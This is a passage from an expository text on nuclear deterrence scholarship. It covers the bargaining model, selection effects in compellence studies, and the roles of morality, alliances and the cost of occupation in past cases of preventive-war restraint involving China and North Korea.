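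The bargaining model gives a reason to distrust both results. Suppose one state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war and demands 70 percent of the prize, while another has a 90 percent chance and demands 90 percent. Their rivals may be equally likely to accept, so the two states' demands would succeed equally often even though the stronger state gets more. Sechser and Fuhrmann used this kind of argument to explain why conventional strength had no clear effect in their data. According to a commentary on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the same argument must also apply to their finding about nuclear weapons.

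A government may hold back a threat if it expects its rival to refuse, and a rival that expects to lose may give way before anyone threatens it. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that most studies on both sides of the debate neglect this selection effect and have therefore drawn unwarranted conclusions. The leading state's gain from war, G, depends on how much it could win by threats alone, and these studies do not show how much that is.

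### Other explanations for restraint

The American nuclear monopoly is the clearest evidence that something besides the threat of nuclear retaliation can stop a leading state from attacking. Moral restraint is one possibility. American leaders in the 1940s avoided open talk of preventive war, and President Johnson's advisers rejected "unprovoked" action in 1964. But moral objections did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. They may apply more strongly to starting a nuclear war than a conventional one, or they may matter most when an attack already looks unattractive for other reasons.

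Alliances restrained leading states because a rival could retaliate against their allies, as with Western Europe in the 1940s, Taiwan in 1964 and South Korea in 1994. Alliances could also bring another great power into the war. In 1964 Robert Johnson warned that China or the Soviet Union might mistake a limited bombing campaign for the start of a major attack on China. A leading state with no exposed allies would have fewer reasons to hold back against a rival with no powerful friends.

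Victory is also worth less because conquest and occupation are difficult. This difficulty worried Eisenhower in 1954 and was central to China's strategy in 1969. It matters less if the leading state wants only to destroy a weapons programme, but the benefit may then last only until the rival rebuilds.

In most cases several reasons favoured restraint at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The evidence about leaders' motives is also incomplete and sometimes misleading. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1988 that the discussions about attacking China had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But documents that Burr and Richelson later obtained show contingency plans for air attacks and repeated approaches to the Soviet Union, two of them by Bundy. Francis Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns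 that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, while policymakers want general lessons that history may not provide.

Isolating the effect of the threat of nuclear retaliation would require a rival with a few vulnerable nuclear weapons and no other way to hurt the leading state or its allies. If the leading state had much to gain from victory and still held back, fear of those weapons would be the most likely reason. Neither China in 1969 nor North Korea meets these conditions. China had vulnerable nuclear weapons but also an enormous army, and North Korea has artillery within range of Seoul as well as nuclear weapons.
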